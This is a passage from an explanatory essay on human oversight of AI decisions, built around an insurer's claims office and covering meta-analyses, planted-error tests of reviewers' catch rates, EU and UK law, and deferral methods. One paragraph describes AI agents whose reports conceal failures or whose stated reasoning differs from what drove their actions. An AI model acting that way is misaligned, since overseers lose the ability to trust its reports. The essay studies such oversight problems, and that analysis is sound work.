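Besides missing errors because of automation bias, a reviewer can also spoil good decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on the net effect. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the insurer's clerks do.

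Vaccaro and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Human and AI together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
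| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

An office that compares its clerks' performance before and after they got the machine will probably see an improvement, as in the first row. It may credit the combination of clerk and machine, although the machine alone might have done better.

One set of experiments in the review shows both outcomes, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits these results.

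Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference on average. A vendor who promises that explanations will help clerks catch more errors should have to provide evidence.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to online workers doing small paid tasks. The AI systems are now old, and in most tasks people chose from a fixed list. When people had to create something, the average was slightly positive (+0.19), which could be due to chance but was significantly better than the average for decisions (−0.27).

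If the old pattern holds, more accurate AI will move more tasks into the bottom row, where giving a human the final say does harm. But people may have more to add to the long pieces of work that agents produce. Among the newer studies, Agarwal and colleagues' trial with radiologists fits the old pattern, since access to an accurate AI didn't improve the doctors' performance on average. The Anthropic analysts' work had far fewer serious flaws when they used an agent, but nobody measured the agent working alone, so we can't tell whether the analysts added anything.

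If an insurer's machine has already outperformed its clerks on the same claims, the insurer can sensibly start by assuming that letting the clerks freely change the machine's decisions will make the results worse. A test in its own office could show otherwise.

### Too much to read

The fraud model gives a clerk one proposal per claim, but an AI agent that collects documents, writes to the claimant and calculates a payment gives her far more. If it asked for permission at 12 points in each claim, the insurer's clerks would receive 120,000 requests a year. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as *approval fatigue*, in which users who approve many prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving. Every careful check also delays the work these users are trying to do with the agent.

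At Anthropic, reading everything would take at least half of the working week, so people use shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users take fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless oversight could feed back into the next model, because developers train models partly on people's responses.

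The agent's report may leave out what the reviewer most needs to know. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's report can conceal failures and that its stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions. In the claims office, an agent might fail to open the plumber's report, refuse the claim for lack of evidence and not mention the unopened report. A clerk who read only the agent's summary would think the refusal was reasonable. The insurer could have ordinary software list every document the agent failed to open, so that the clerk doesn't have to rely on the agent for that information.

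An office can't judge its reviewers just by how often it later reverses a decision. Suppose agents double the number of claims an insurer settles, and the share it later reverses stays at 3%, so the number of reversals also doubles. The reviewers may be coping well, or the agents' work may have needed little correction. Mistakes may also be going unnoticed, since the insurer reverses only the ones somebody finds.

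Reviewers also need to believe that their work matters. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which would be a light load in a claims office. The tutors still found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked being able to share examples with one another. But they still doubted that their comments made a difference, and this was reasonable because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors can't represent reviewers in general, but an insurer could avoid this problem by telling clerks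 every month which of their corrections had proved right and what had changed as a result.

Even a clerk who sees a mistake may not be able to stop it. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied the oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory, says effective oversight requires, among other things, knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it does, timely intervention and meaningful control. A clerk without real authority lacks meaningful control, and one who first sees a refusal after the letter has gone out cannot intervene in time.

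### A reviewer as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring a person to oversee a faulty system can be worse than requiring no oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, although research suggests that people can't do so reliably. The promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it should have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the blame can fall on the person assigned to oversee it.

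The insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose its clerks are wrong on 7% of claims, or 700 a year, and a vendor offers a machine that is wrong on 8%. The manager would normally turn it down, but he buys it because he assumes that clerks reviewing its proposals will catch 80% of its 800 errors and leave only 160. In fact they catch 24%, which leaves 608, and they wrongly change 2% of the 9,200 correct proposals, which adds 184. The office ends up with 792 errors a year, compared with 700 when the clerks worked alone.

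A poor safeguard is still better than none if the office was going to use the machine anyway and the clerks don't spoil too many good decisions, since 24% of the victims get their money. This argument fails in the example above, because the office adopted the machine on the strength of the safeguard. Reviewers might also do better with more support. Mitchell and colleagues, who share many of Green's doubts, want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. These remedies are plausible, but an office that adopts them still needs to check whether its catch rate has risen.

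Crootof and colleagues' list of nine roles suggests a third reply. A person who catches few errors may still treat a claimant with dignity or take responsibility for the decision. This is a good answer for an office that keeps a clerk for those reasons, but not for one that has told its customers that a clerk will catch the machine's mistakes.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before it adopts either. The public should then be able to examine the case. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the people and leave the algorithms running. An insurer can fairly cheaply produce evidence that its oversight works.

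### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give reviewers mistakes that the office already knows about. Airport security uses a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The insurer could use the 2,200 past claims that its investigators examined to compare the clerks with the machine. If the machine is wrong on 5% of claims, about 110 of its proposals in that set are mistakes and 2,090 are correct.

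The office can feed these claims, with the machine's original proposals, into the clerks' ordinary queue over a few months. It should change names and dates, and give each claim to someone who hasn't seen it before. The clerks should have their usual time limit and interruptions. A programmer must make sure that no letter or payment goes out on a test claim, and that any real claim the test delays gets priority.

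The machine's own mistakes make better tests than invented ones, which tend to be too obvious. It also matters to keep them at 5% of the test claims, because in a special session where half of the proposals were wrong, clerks would soon become suspicious and catch far more errors than on a normal day. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The office should tell clerks beforehand that the queue will contain test claims, and show them afterwards which ones they were.

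The test also has to measure the *false override rate*, the share of the machine's correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. For every 100 claims, review removes 100 × *e* × *c* errors and adds 100 × (1 − *e*) × *f*. It reduces the total only if

*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

If a machine is wrong on 5% of claims, review helps only if *f* is less than a nineteenth of *c*. Clerks who catch 40% of the errors do harm overall if they wrongly change more than 2.1% of the correct decisions. If the machine improves until it is wrong on only 1% of claims, that limit falls to 0.4%.

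Suppose the clerks catch 44 of the 110 planted errors, or 40%, and wrongly change 42 of the 2,090 correct proposals, or 2%. Over a year of 10,000 claims, they would fix 200 errors and create 190. At five minutes a claim, their reviews would take more than 830 hours and leave the insurer with ten fewer errors. Even that small gain is uncertain because, allowing for chance, the clerks might fix between about 155 and 245 errors and create between about 140 and 255.

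The formula treats all errors as equally bad. An office that weights them differently should calculate both rates separately for refusals and payments. Review may be worthwhile if clerks catch many wrongful refusals, even if they also let some fraud through.

The total can also hide large differences between kinds of mistake:

| What the machine got wrong | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
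| It misread a figure or a date | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| It lacked a document | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| It applied the wrong policy rule | 45 | 3 | 7% |
| All errors | 110 | 44 | 40% |

These clerks are good proofreaders, but they give almost no protection against a wrong rule, which can affect hundreds of claims at once. If the office keeps them in the loop because it fears another Robodebt, it has chosen the wrong safeguard.

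To find out why clerks miss an error, the office can check whether they opened the relevant document. If they didn't, they may have too many claims or have stopped expecting mistakes. If they did, the office can give similar claims to other clerks without showing them the machine's proposal. If 80% of those clerks reach the right answer, compared with 40% of those who saw the wrong proposal, the staff know how to decide such claims but the machine's answer misleads them, and more training in policy rules won't help much. If both groups get only 40% right, the clerks don't know how to decide these claims, and hiding the proposal won't help. Clerks who tell the tester that they saw the error but approved the proposal anyway need more authority, or a manager who doesn't punish them for slowing the queue.

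Managers should not reward clerks for the number of planted errors they catch, because the easiest way to catch more is to reverse more decisions, which would also raise the false override rate. A clerk who reversed every proposal would catch every error but get 95% of claims wrong.

The same method can test a specific warning. The clerk who predicted that the machine would refuse the council's boiler claims is probably right. Before the winter, the office can add 20 made-up refusals of that kind to the queue without telling her colleagues what to look for. If most of her colleagues approve the refusals, a human in the loop won't protect the tenants, and the office will have to repair the machine or brief its staff before the first real claim arrives.

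## Deciding where a person should decide whatever the accuracy

A clerk who isn't predicting a mistake might still say that a person should decide whether a widow receives the money from her husband's life insurance, even after the insurer has fixed every fault its tests found.

A manager can check for this by asking her whether she would still object if somebody proved that the machine makes no errors. "No errors" means that the machine always reaches the answer that someone who knew all the facts would reach by applying the office's own standards.

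| Objection | Would it survive the proof? |
|---|---|
| "It will refuse honest people" | No |
| "A wrongful refusal could cost someone her home, and we can't undo that" | No, because there would be no wrongful refusals |
| "She should be able to put her case to someone" | Yes |
| "Nobody would answer for the decision" | Mostly, since even a correct refusal needs someone to defend it |
| "We shouldn't judge her by what her neighbours did" | Yes, even if their claims are a good guide to hers |
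| "We could never take the job back" | Yes |

The second objection is a reason to demand fewer errors, so the office can answer it with tests, although people often treat it as a matter of principle. Some objectors will reply that the imagined proof is impossible, because reasonable people who knew all the facts would still disagree about the case. That reply is a good sign that the decision is about values.

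An objection to automating a decision may be weak even if it still applies once the system is proven accurate. It may also be a reason to involve a person at some stage other than approval.

### Reasons and a hearing

If a court replaced trials with a machine that was never wrong about guilt, the people it convicted would not have heard the case against them or told their side. Many people would find this unacceptable because they think anyone who takes away a person's liberty, job or money owes that person reasons and a hearing. Crootof and colleagues connect this to legitimacy, arguing that people can tell their side only if they know the case against them. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more.

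Some critics go further and argue that a machine's judgement violates a person's dignity by reducing her to data. Crootof and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker claim, that a human decision-maker matters because of what he does, such as listening to the person or letting her contest the decision. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, calls the stronger view "neo-Luddite". The weaker claim is easier to defend, since a clerk who spends 40 seconds on the widow's file and never speaks to her shows her little more respect than a machine would.

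The best reply is that a claimant can get reasons and a hearing even when a machine makes the first decision. If the machine applies a published rule, such as not paying for damage that began before the policy did, she has a reason she can check and dispute. A clerk who has to justify a score without understanding it can only make up a reason. The hearing can also come after the decision, if the person who hears her can reverse it in time.

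For most claims this reply succeeds. The insurer could let the machine decide and offer everyone it refuses a prompt conversation with someone who has the authority to pay. The reply fails when the machine can't give a reason the claimant could dispute, or when an appeal would come too late to help her. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the machine, and asks whether the person subject to the decision can still understand and question it. An insurer that took this seriously would ask refused claimants, as well as its clerks, how well the process works.

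### Someone who can answer

An organisation that delegates a decision may be tempted to tell people that the computer refused them and nobody can help. For a claim on a cracked windscreen, it is enough to have a named person who is responsible for the system and can explain the policy and correct a bad refusal. That is better than having a clerk who serves as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for decisions they have little control over.

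But the owner may be unable to answer for a particular case. A claims director can explain why she bought a fraud model and how she tested it, but if the model relied on a pattern in thousands of old files, she may have no idea why it refused a particular widow's claim. A hospital director may also be unable to explain why an operation went wrong, but there the surgeon can explain what she did and why.

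The argument for having a person decide is strongest where people should get an answer about their own case from whoever decided it, as with a prison sentence or the removal of a child from its parents. These decisions need someone who has made up her own mind. Crootof and colleagues say she would need power, information, judgement and time to do this.

### Choices about values

Before a machine can decide, somebody has to choose what it should measure. Ji gives examples in which need is measured as predicted cost and merit as a score. These choices can be objectionable even when the predictions are accurate. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped British school-leavers from sitting their A-level exams, an algorithm used their schools' past results to help set their grades. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that other students' past performance can't be relevant to the grade a student's own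 performance merits. A student could make this objection even if she accepted that the algorithm had predicted her result perfectly.

Defenders of delegation can answer that people should choose the values once, in public, and let the machine apply them to everyone, as the insurer does with its threshold for refusing claims.

This works only for choices that somebody can write down beforehand. UK public law limits how far officials can commit themselves in advance. Pinsent Masons explain that a decision-maker who can choose among several outcomes would unlawfully "fetter" that discretion by only accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. For example, a housing officer who could offer a tenant a repayment plan must still consider one even if the software recommends only eviction or no action. The rule binds public bodies, but a private insurer can make the same mistake. If its system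 can only pay or refuse a claim, staff might not think of paying a widow half the money now while they wait for a missing certificate.

### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent doesn't need a human in the loop, but it must provide human intervention afterwards if the person asks, and let them give their point of view and contest the decision.

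In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

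The court held that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and that this calculation was automated. The score's effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores, and the bank couldn't explain them because it hadn't calculated them. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

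If an insurer buys fraud scores from another company and refuses nearly every claimant above a certain score, the supplier may be making automated decisions about claimants, even though a clerk signs every letter.

The ruling doesn't settle how much a reviewer must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Crootof and colleagues quote European regulatory guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without influencing the result doesn't count as oversight. Some scholars read "solely" more literally, so that even nominal human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A firm that relies on their reading takes a risk. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825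 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under the article.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the proposal to weaken the article had disappeared from a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the EU adopts a change, the existing Article 22 applies.

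Britain loosened its version in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as medical records. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can further define what counts as meaningful. With these safeguards, a British insurer could therefore let a machine refuse a claim for a boiler, but it would usually need explicit consent or a specific legal basis to do the same with a claim for a back injury.

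Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that fairness may also require a British public body to tell people enough to understand how it reached a decision. Mondaq's *AI and public law where are we now* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector. The Commission acknowledges that even the question of whether a public body may lawfully use automation to carry out a particular statutory function is unsettled.

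The EU's AI Act adds design requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that this competence depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. A confident-looking risk score may weaken that competence by giving a professional less reason to ask a colleague for advice.

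These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards, guidance and national authorities. Even then, Article 14 may not apply to the insurer, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention fraud checks on household claims.

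None of these laws requires the reviewer to catch a minimum share of the machine's errors. A trained clerk with the full file and the power to reverse a refusal could satisfy all of these laws and still miss most of the errors.

### A human for show

The strictest data-protection rules apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, so a firm has a reason to add one who does very little. The title of *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is modelled on "greenwashing" and refers to language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does. That person may be a token reviewer, who lets the firm claim that its decisions aren't solely automated.

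Other areas of law besides data protection encourage this too. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. According to Crootof and colleagues, teachers in Texas successfully challenged an algorithm that rated their work because they couldn't find out how it reached its conclusions. Having a human in the process makes such challenges harder.

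The law can also encourage firms to take people out of decisions. YouTube reportedly automates the removal of copyrighted material partly because a human reviewer would be expected to do a more complex legal analysis. Firms may therefore add or remove a human for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence for it. An insurer can answer if it has measured its clerks' overrides and the share of errors they catch, but not if it knows only that a clerk clicked "approve" 10,000 times.

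Regulators who sincerely want better decisions can still end up with an ineffective reviewer. Machines are fast and consistent, and people understand context, so a regulator adds a person to the machine and expects the strengths of both. But the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the *MABA-MABA trap*, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

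A self-driving car that follows lanes well but can't identify debris in the road might hand control to the driver when it meets some, just when the driver has least time to react. American safety regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before a crash. In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The ship hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

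Adding a person can still help. An audit of Michigan's MiDAS system found that 93% of its fully automatic fraud accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. The reviewers also let many false accusations through.

Crootof and colleagues advise regulators to state why a person is involved and then design the whole system around that purpose. Different purposes can conflict. A clerk whose job is to listen to the widow needs an hour with her, while one whose job is to catch misread invoices may need to get through thirty files in that time.

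### Power that is hard to take back

After ten years of delegation, the insurer might have nobody left who could decide a claim, and its supplier might know that. Even if the machine had made no errors by the standards of the day, the insurer would be in trouble if it later wanted to change those standards. Ji adapts the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, which means facing a momentous choice as one's own, and *drifting* into a future through inertia. An office could drift by delegating one kind of claim at a time, each for a good reason, without deciding to give up its ability to do the work.

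An insurer can guard against this by keeping some clerks practised at handling claims, owning its data and negotiating a contract it can leave. Human institutions can be hard to change too. For a single firm, then, the problem is mostly a cost to budget for. It is much more serious for a whole society, because no outside body could step in to restore human control.

AI leaders argued about this in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without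 naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

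The distinction is useful because a passenger who lets a car drive still chooses the destination and can take the bus tomorrow. It is harder to apply to a public agency. Calculating one person's benefit debt is a task, but Robodebt calculated debts for so many people that it in effect set welfare policy. Whether a machine is governing depends on who sets its goals, how many people it affects and whether they can stop it. All three men publicly favour human control, but their statements do not specify which decisions a person must make.

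Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and called for institutions, especially international ones, to put known ethical principles into practice.

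His position can lead to worse outcomes. Bail is a decision about freedom, and most of the judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than a simple algorithm. If "oversight" means that a judge must decide every case, the public may have to accept more crime or more people in jail. The increase could be smaller if judges instead set the policy, heard appeals and decided the cases that the policy didn't fit.

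Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military uses of AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both phrases leave open what the human must do. An officer with 40 seconds to confirm a target would be "involved", but she might have no more control over the decision than a claims clerk given the same time to confirm a refusal.

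## Choosing which cases a person reviews, and handing over in stages

Some claims need a human decision however accurate the machine is, because the law or the claimant's right to a hearing requires one. The insurer still has thousands of other claims and a limited number of clerks. For each of these claims, it can ask whether a clerk's review is likely to do more good than harm, and whether the benefit is worth the clerk's time.

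### What one review is worth

Let *e*, *c* and *f* again be the machine's error rate, the clerk's catch rate and her false override rate. Each error she corrects prevents a loss of *L*₁, each correct decision she spoils causes a loss of *L*₂, and the review costs *r* in staff time either way. On average, one review is therefore worth

*e* × *c* × *L*₁ − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L*₂ − *r*.

Suppose the machine is wrong on 5% of claims and, in a test with planted errors, the clerks caught 50% of its mistakes and wrongly changed 2% of its correct decisions. Either kind of error costs £1,000, and a review costs £8. The average review prevents £25 of losses (0.05 × 0.50 × £1,000), causes £19 (0.95 × 0.02 × £1,000) and takes £8 of the clerk's time, so the insurer loses £2. Reviewing all 10,000 claims a year therefore costs it £20,000 more than letting the machine decide alone.

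Many machines attach a confidence score to each answer, and if the scores are any good, most of the errors will be among the least certain answers. Sorted by certainty into five equal groups, the insurer's claims might look like this:

| Group of 2,000 claims | Machine's error rate | Value of one review | Value of reviewing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 18% | +£65.60 | +£131,200 |
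| Second | 4% | −£7.20 | −£14,400 |
| Third | 1.5% | −£20.20 | −£40,400 |
| Fourth | 1% | −£22.80 | −£45,600 |
| Most certain | 0.5% | −£25.40 | −£50,800 |
| All 10,000 claims | 5% | −£2.00 | −£20,000 |

Reviewing only the least certain fifth of claims gains £131,200 a year. The clerks' skill is unchanged, but they no longer review the other 8,000 claims, where they would have corrected 70 decisions and made 157 correct ones wrong.

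Setting the formula to zero gives the error rate at which a review pays for itself:

*e\** = (*f* × *L*₂ + *r*) / (*c* × *L*₁ + *f* × *L*₂).

Here, a clerk should review any claim that the machine has more than a 28/520 chance (about 5.4%) of getting wrong.

The gain depends heavily on how many errors the clerks catch. If they catch only 20%, reviewing one of the least certain claims is worth £11.60 instead of £65.60, and the yearly gain falls to £23,200. The false override rate matters as much. Clerks who know that the machine's decision was uncertain will probably change more decisions, including correct ones, and if they wrongly change 10% of the correct ones, the gain disappears. The insurer should therefore measure both rates on the doubtful claims themselves.

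The two kinds of error also rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs £1,800 and a wrongful payment £200, the nine-to-one ratio used earlier. When the machine proposes a refusal, a missed error costs £1,800, so a review is worth its cost once the chance of error passes 1.3%. When it proposes a payment, a missed error costs only £200, but a clerk who wrongly changes the payment to a refusal costs the insurer £1,800, so a review is worth its cost only above 32%. An insurer with these costs should have clerks review most of the refusals and hardly any of the payments.

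The formula values claims one at a time, so it leaves out the benefit of a review that exposes a fault affecting 300 others. *L*₁ is also an average, and the loss in a rare case can be far higher. If a mistaken refusal would leave a family homeless at a cost of £50,000, a review is worth more than £200 even when the machine's confidence in the refusal is 99%.

The formula also leaves out the skill that clerks keep through practice. Clerks who see only the strangest fifth of claims may forget what an ordinary one looks like. Having them review 500 of the other claims a year would lose £18.90 per claim on average, or £9,450 in total, which the insurer could treat as a training cost.

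The most serious omission is that confidence scores can be wrong. If the insurer's scores were unrelated to its machine's errors, the "least certain" fifth would have the same 5% error rate as the rest, and each review would lose £2 on average. Asking a language model the same question several times may not solve this, because it may repeat the same mistake, as in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. The insurer has to check that the machine makes more errors on low-scoring claims before it relies on the scores, and check again when the kinds of claim change.

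### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The engineer C. K. Chow, in papers published in 1957 and 1970, worked out the basic rule for when a machine that recognises printed characters should use a *reject option*, which means declining to answer and leaving the character to a person. If declining carries a fixed penalty, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is smaller than that penalty divided by the penalty for an error.

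The claims clerk who takes over can also be wrong. Suppose deciding a claim from scratch takes £20 of a clerk's time, and clerks are wrong 7% of the time, which costs another £70 per claim on average. Passing on a claim then costs £90, so the machine should pass on any claim where its chance of error exceeds 9%. But claims that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people. If clerks are wrong 16% of the time on the fifth of claims the machine is least certain about, passing one on costs £180. The machine's 18% error rate on those claims costs the same, so the insurer gains nothing by passing them on.

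*Learning to defer*, a method that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, is designed to allow for this. Developers train the machine on past human decisions as well as on outcomes, so that it learns to hand over the cases where a person is likely to do better. For example, the machine might be wrong on 20% of claims with blurred photographs and clerks on 24%, while for flood claims the figures might be 12% and 3%. A rule based only on the machine's uncertainty would hand over the claims with blurred photographs first, which would make the results worse. A machine that has learned to defer would hand over the flood claims instead.

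The method needs many claims for which the office knows both the clerk's decision and the right answer. It also learns how particular clerks decide, so if the clerk who knew the local rivers retires, the machine will keep sending flood claims to colleagues who may judge them no better than it does.

Both approaches assume that the person decides the claims she receives the same way she always did. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, drop that assumption for machines that give advice. They expect *selective compliance*, in which people follow advice when they are unsure and ignore it when they think they know better. If people do behave this way, a company should design its advice for the cases where they will follow it.

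They tested this on 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and on personality type. Participants saw only the job, and the algorithm used only the personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but only 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good.

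| Advice that participants received | Assumption behind its design | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess about every applicant | People always follow it | 76.2% |
| The best guess, but no advice on unclear personality types | People follow it when they get it, and otherwise decide sensibly | 78.8% |
| The best guess for sales and communications applicants only | People ignore it for engineers | 81.6% |
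| Both changes together | Both of the last two | 80.1% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but both groups did clearly better than people alone or the algorithm alone. The algorithm behind the best result was not the most accurate one. A company that automatically followed its advice would have turned away some good engineers.

The council boilers show how this could work for the insurer. Suppose 100 claims carry a repeated invoice number. Sixty are honest boiler claims from the council's estate, and 32 of the other 40 are fraudulent. Because most of the claims are honest, the most accurate advice for the whole group is to pay them all, which leaves 32 errors if clerks follow it. If the machine recommends refusing all 100, clerks who recognise the council's contractor will pay those 60 and refuse the other 40, making only 8 errors. But clerks who simply approve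 the recommendation will make 68. An office should therefore measure how independently its clerks judge claims before it designs advice that relies on their independence.

The experiment also gave participants much clearer information than they would have in an office. They had a chart showing exactly how job and personality combined, and could tell from it when to distrust the algorithm. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and in that group the differences between designs were mostly not significant.

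Advice can also make disagreement feel risky. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Suppose paying a fraudulent claim and refusing an honest one each cost £1,000, so a clerk should pay any claim with less than a 50% chance of being fraudulent. If the machine recommends refusal and she expects to lose another £1,000 for wrongly overriding it, she will pay only when she puts the chance of fraud below 33% (1,000/3,000). A clerk who has spoken to the plumber and correctly puts it at 40% will protect herself by refusing a claim that is probably honest.

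One remedy in their model is for the machine to output "don't know" when its confidence is lowest. This removes the penalty for disagreeing with it in the cases where the person's own information matters most. The result is theoretical, but it fits the trial with radiologists, who became less accurate when they saw the AI's low-confidence predictions. An insurer that sends doubtful claims to clerks should at least test sending them without a recommendation.

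Reviewers may also prefer to check doubtful cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about making sure borderline answers got a fair grade.

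### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides the largest randomised test of this kind of division. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 and above, they looked first at the plain image and then at a version with suspicious areas marked. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

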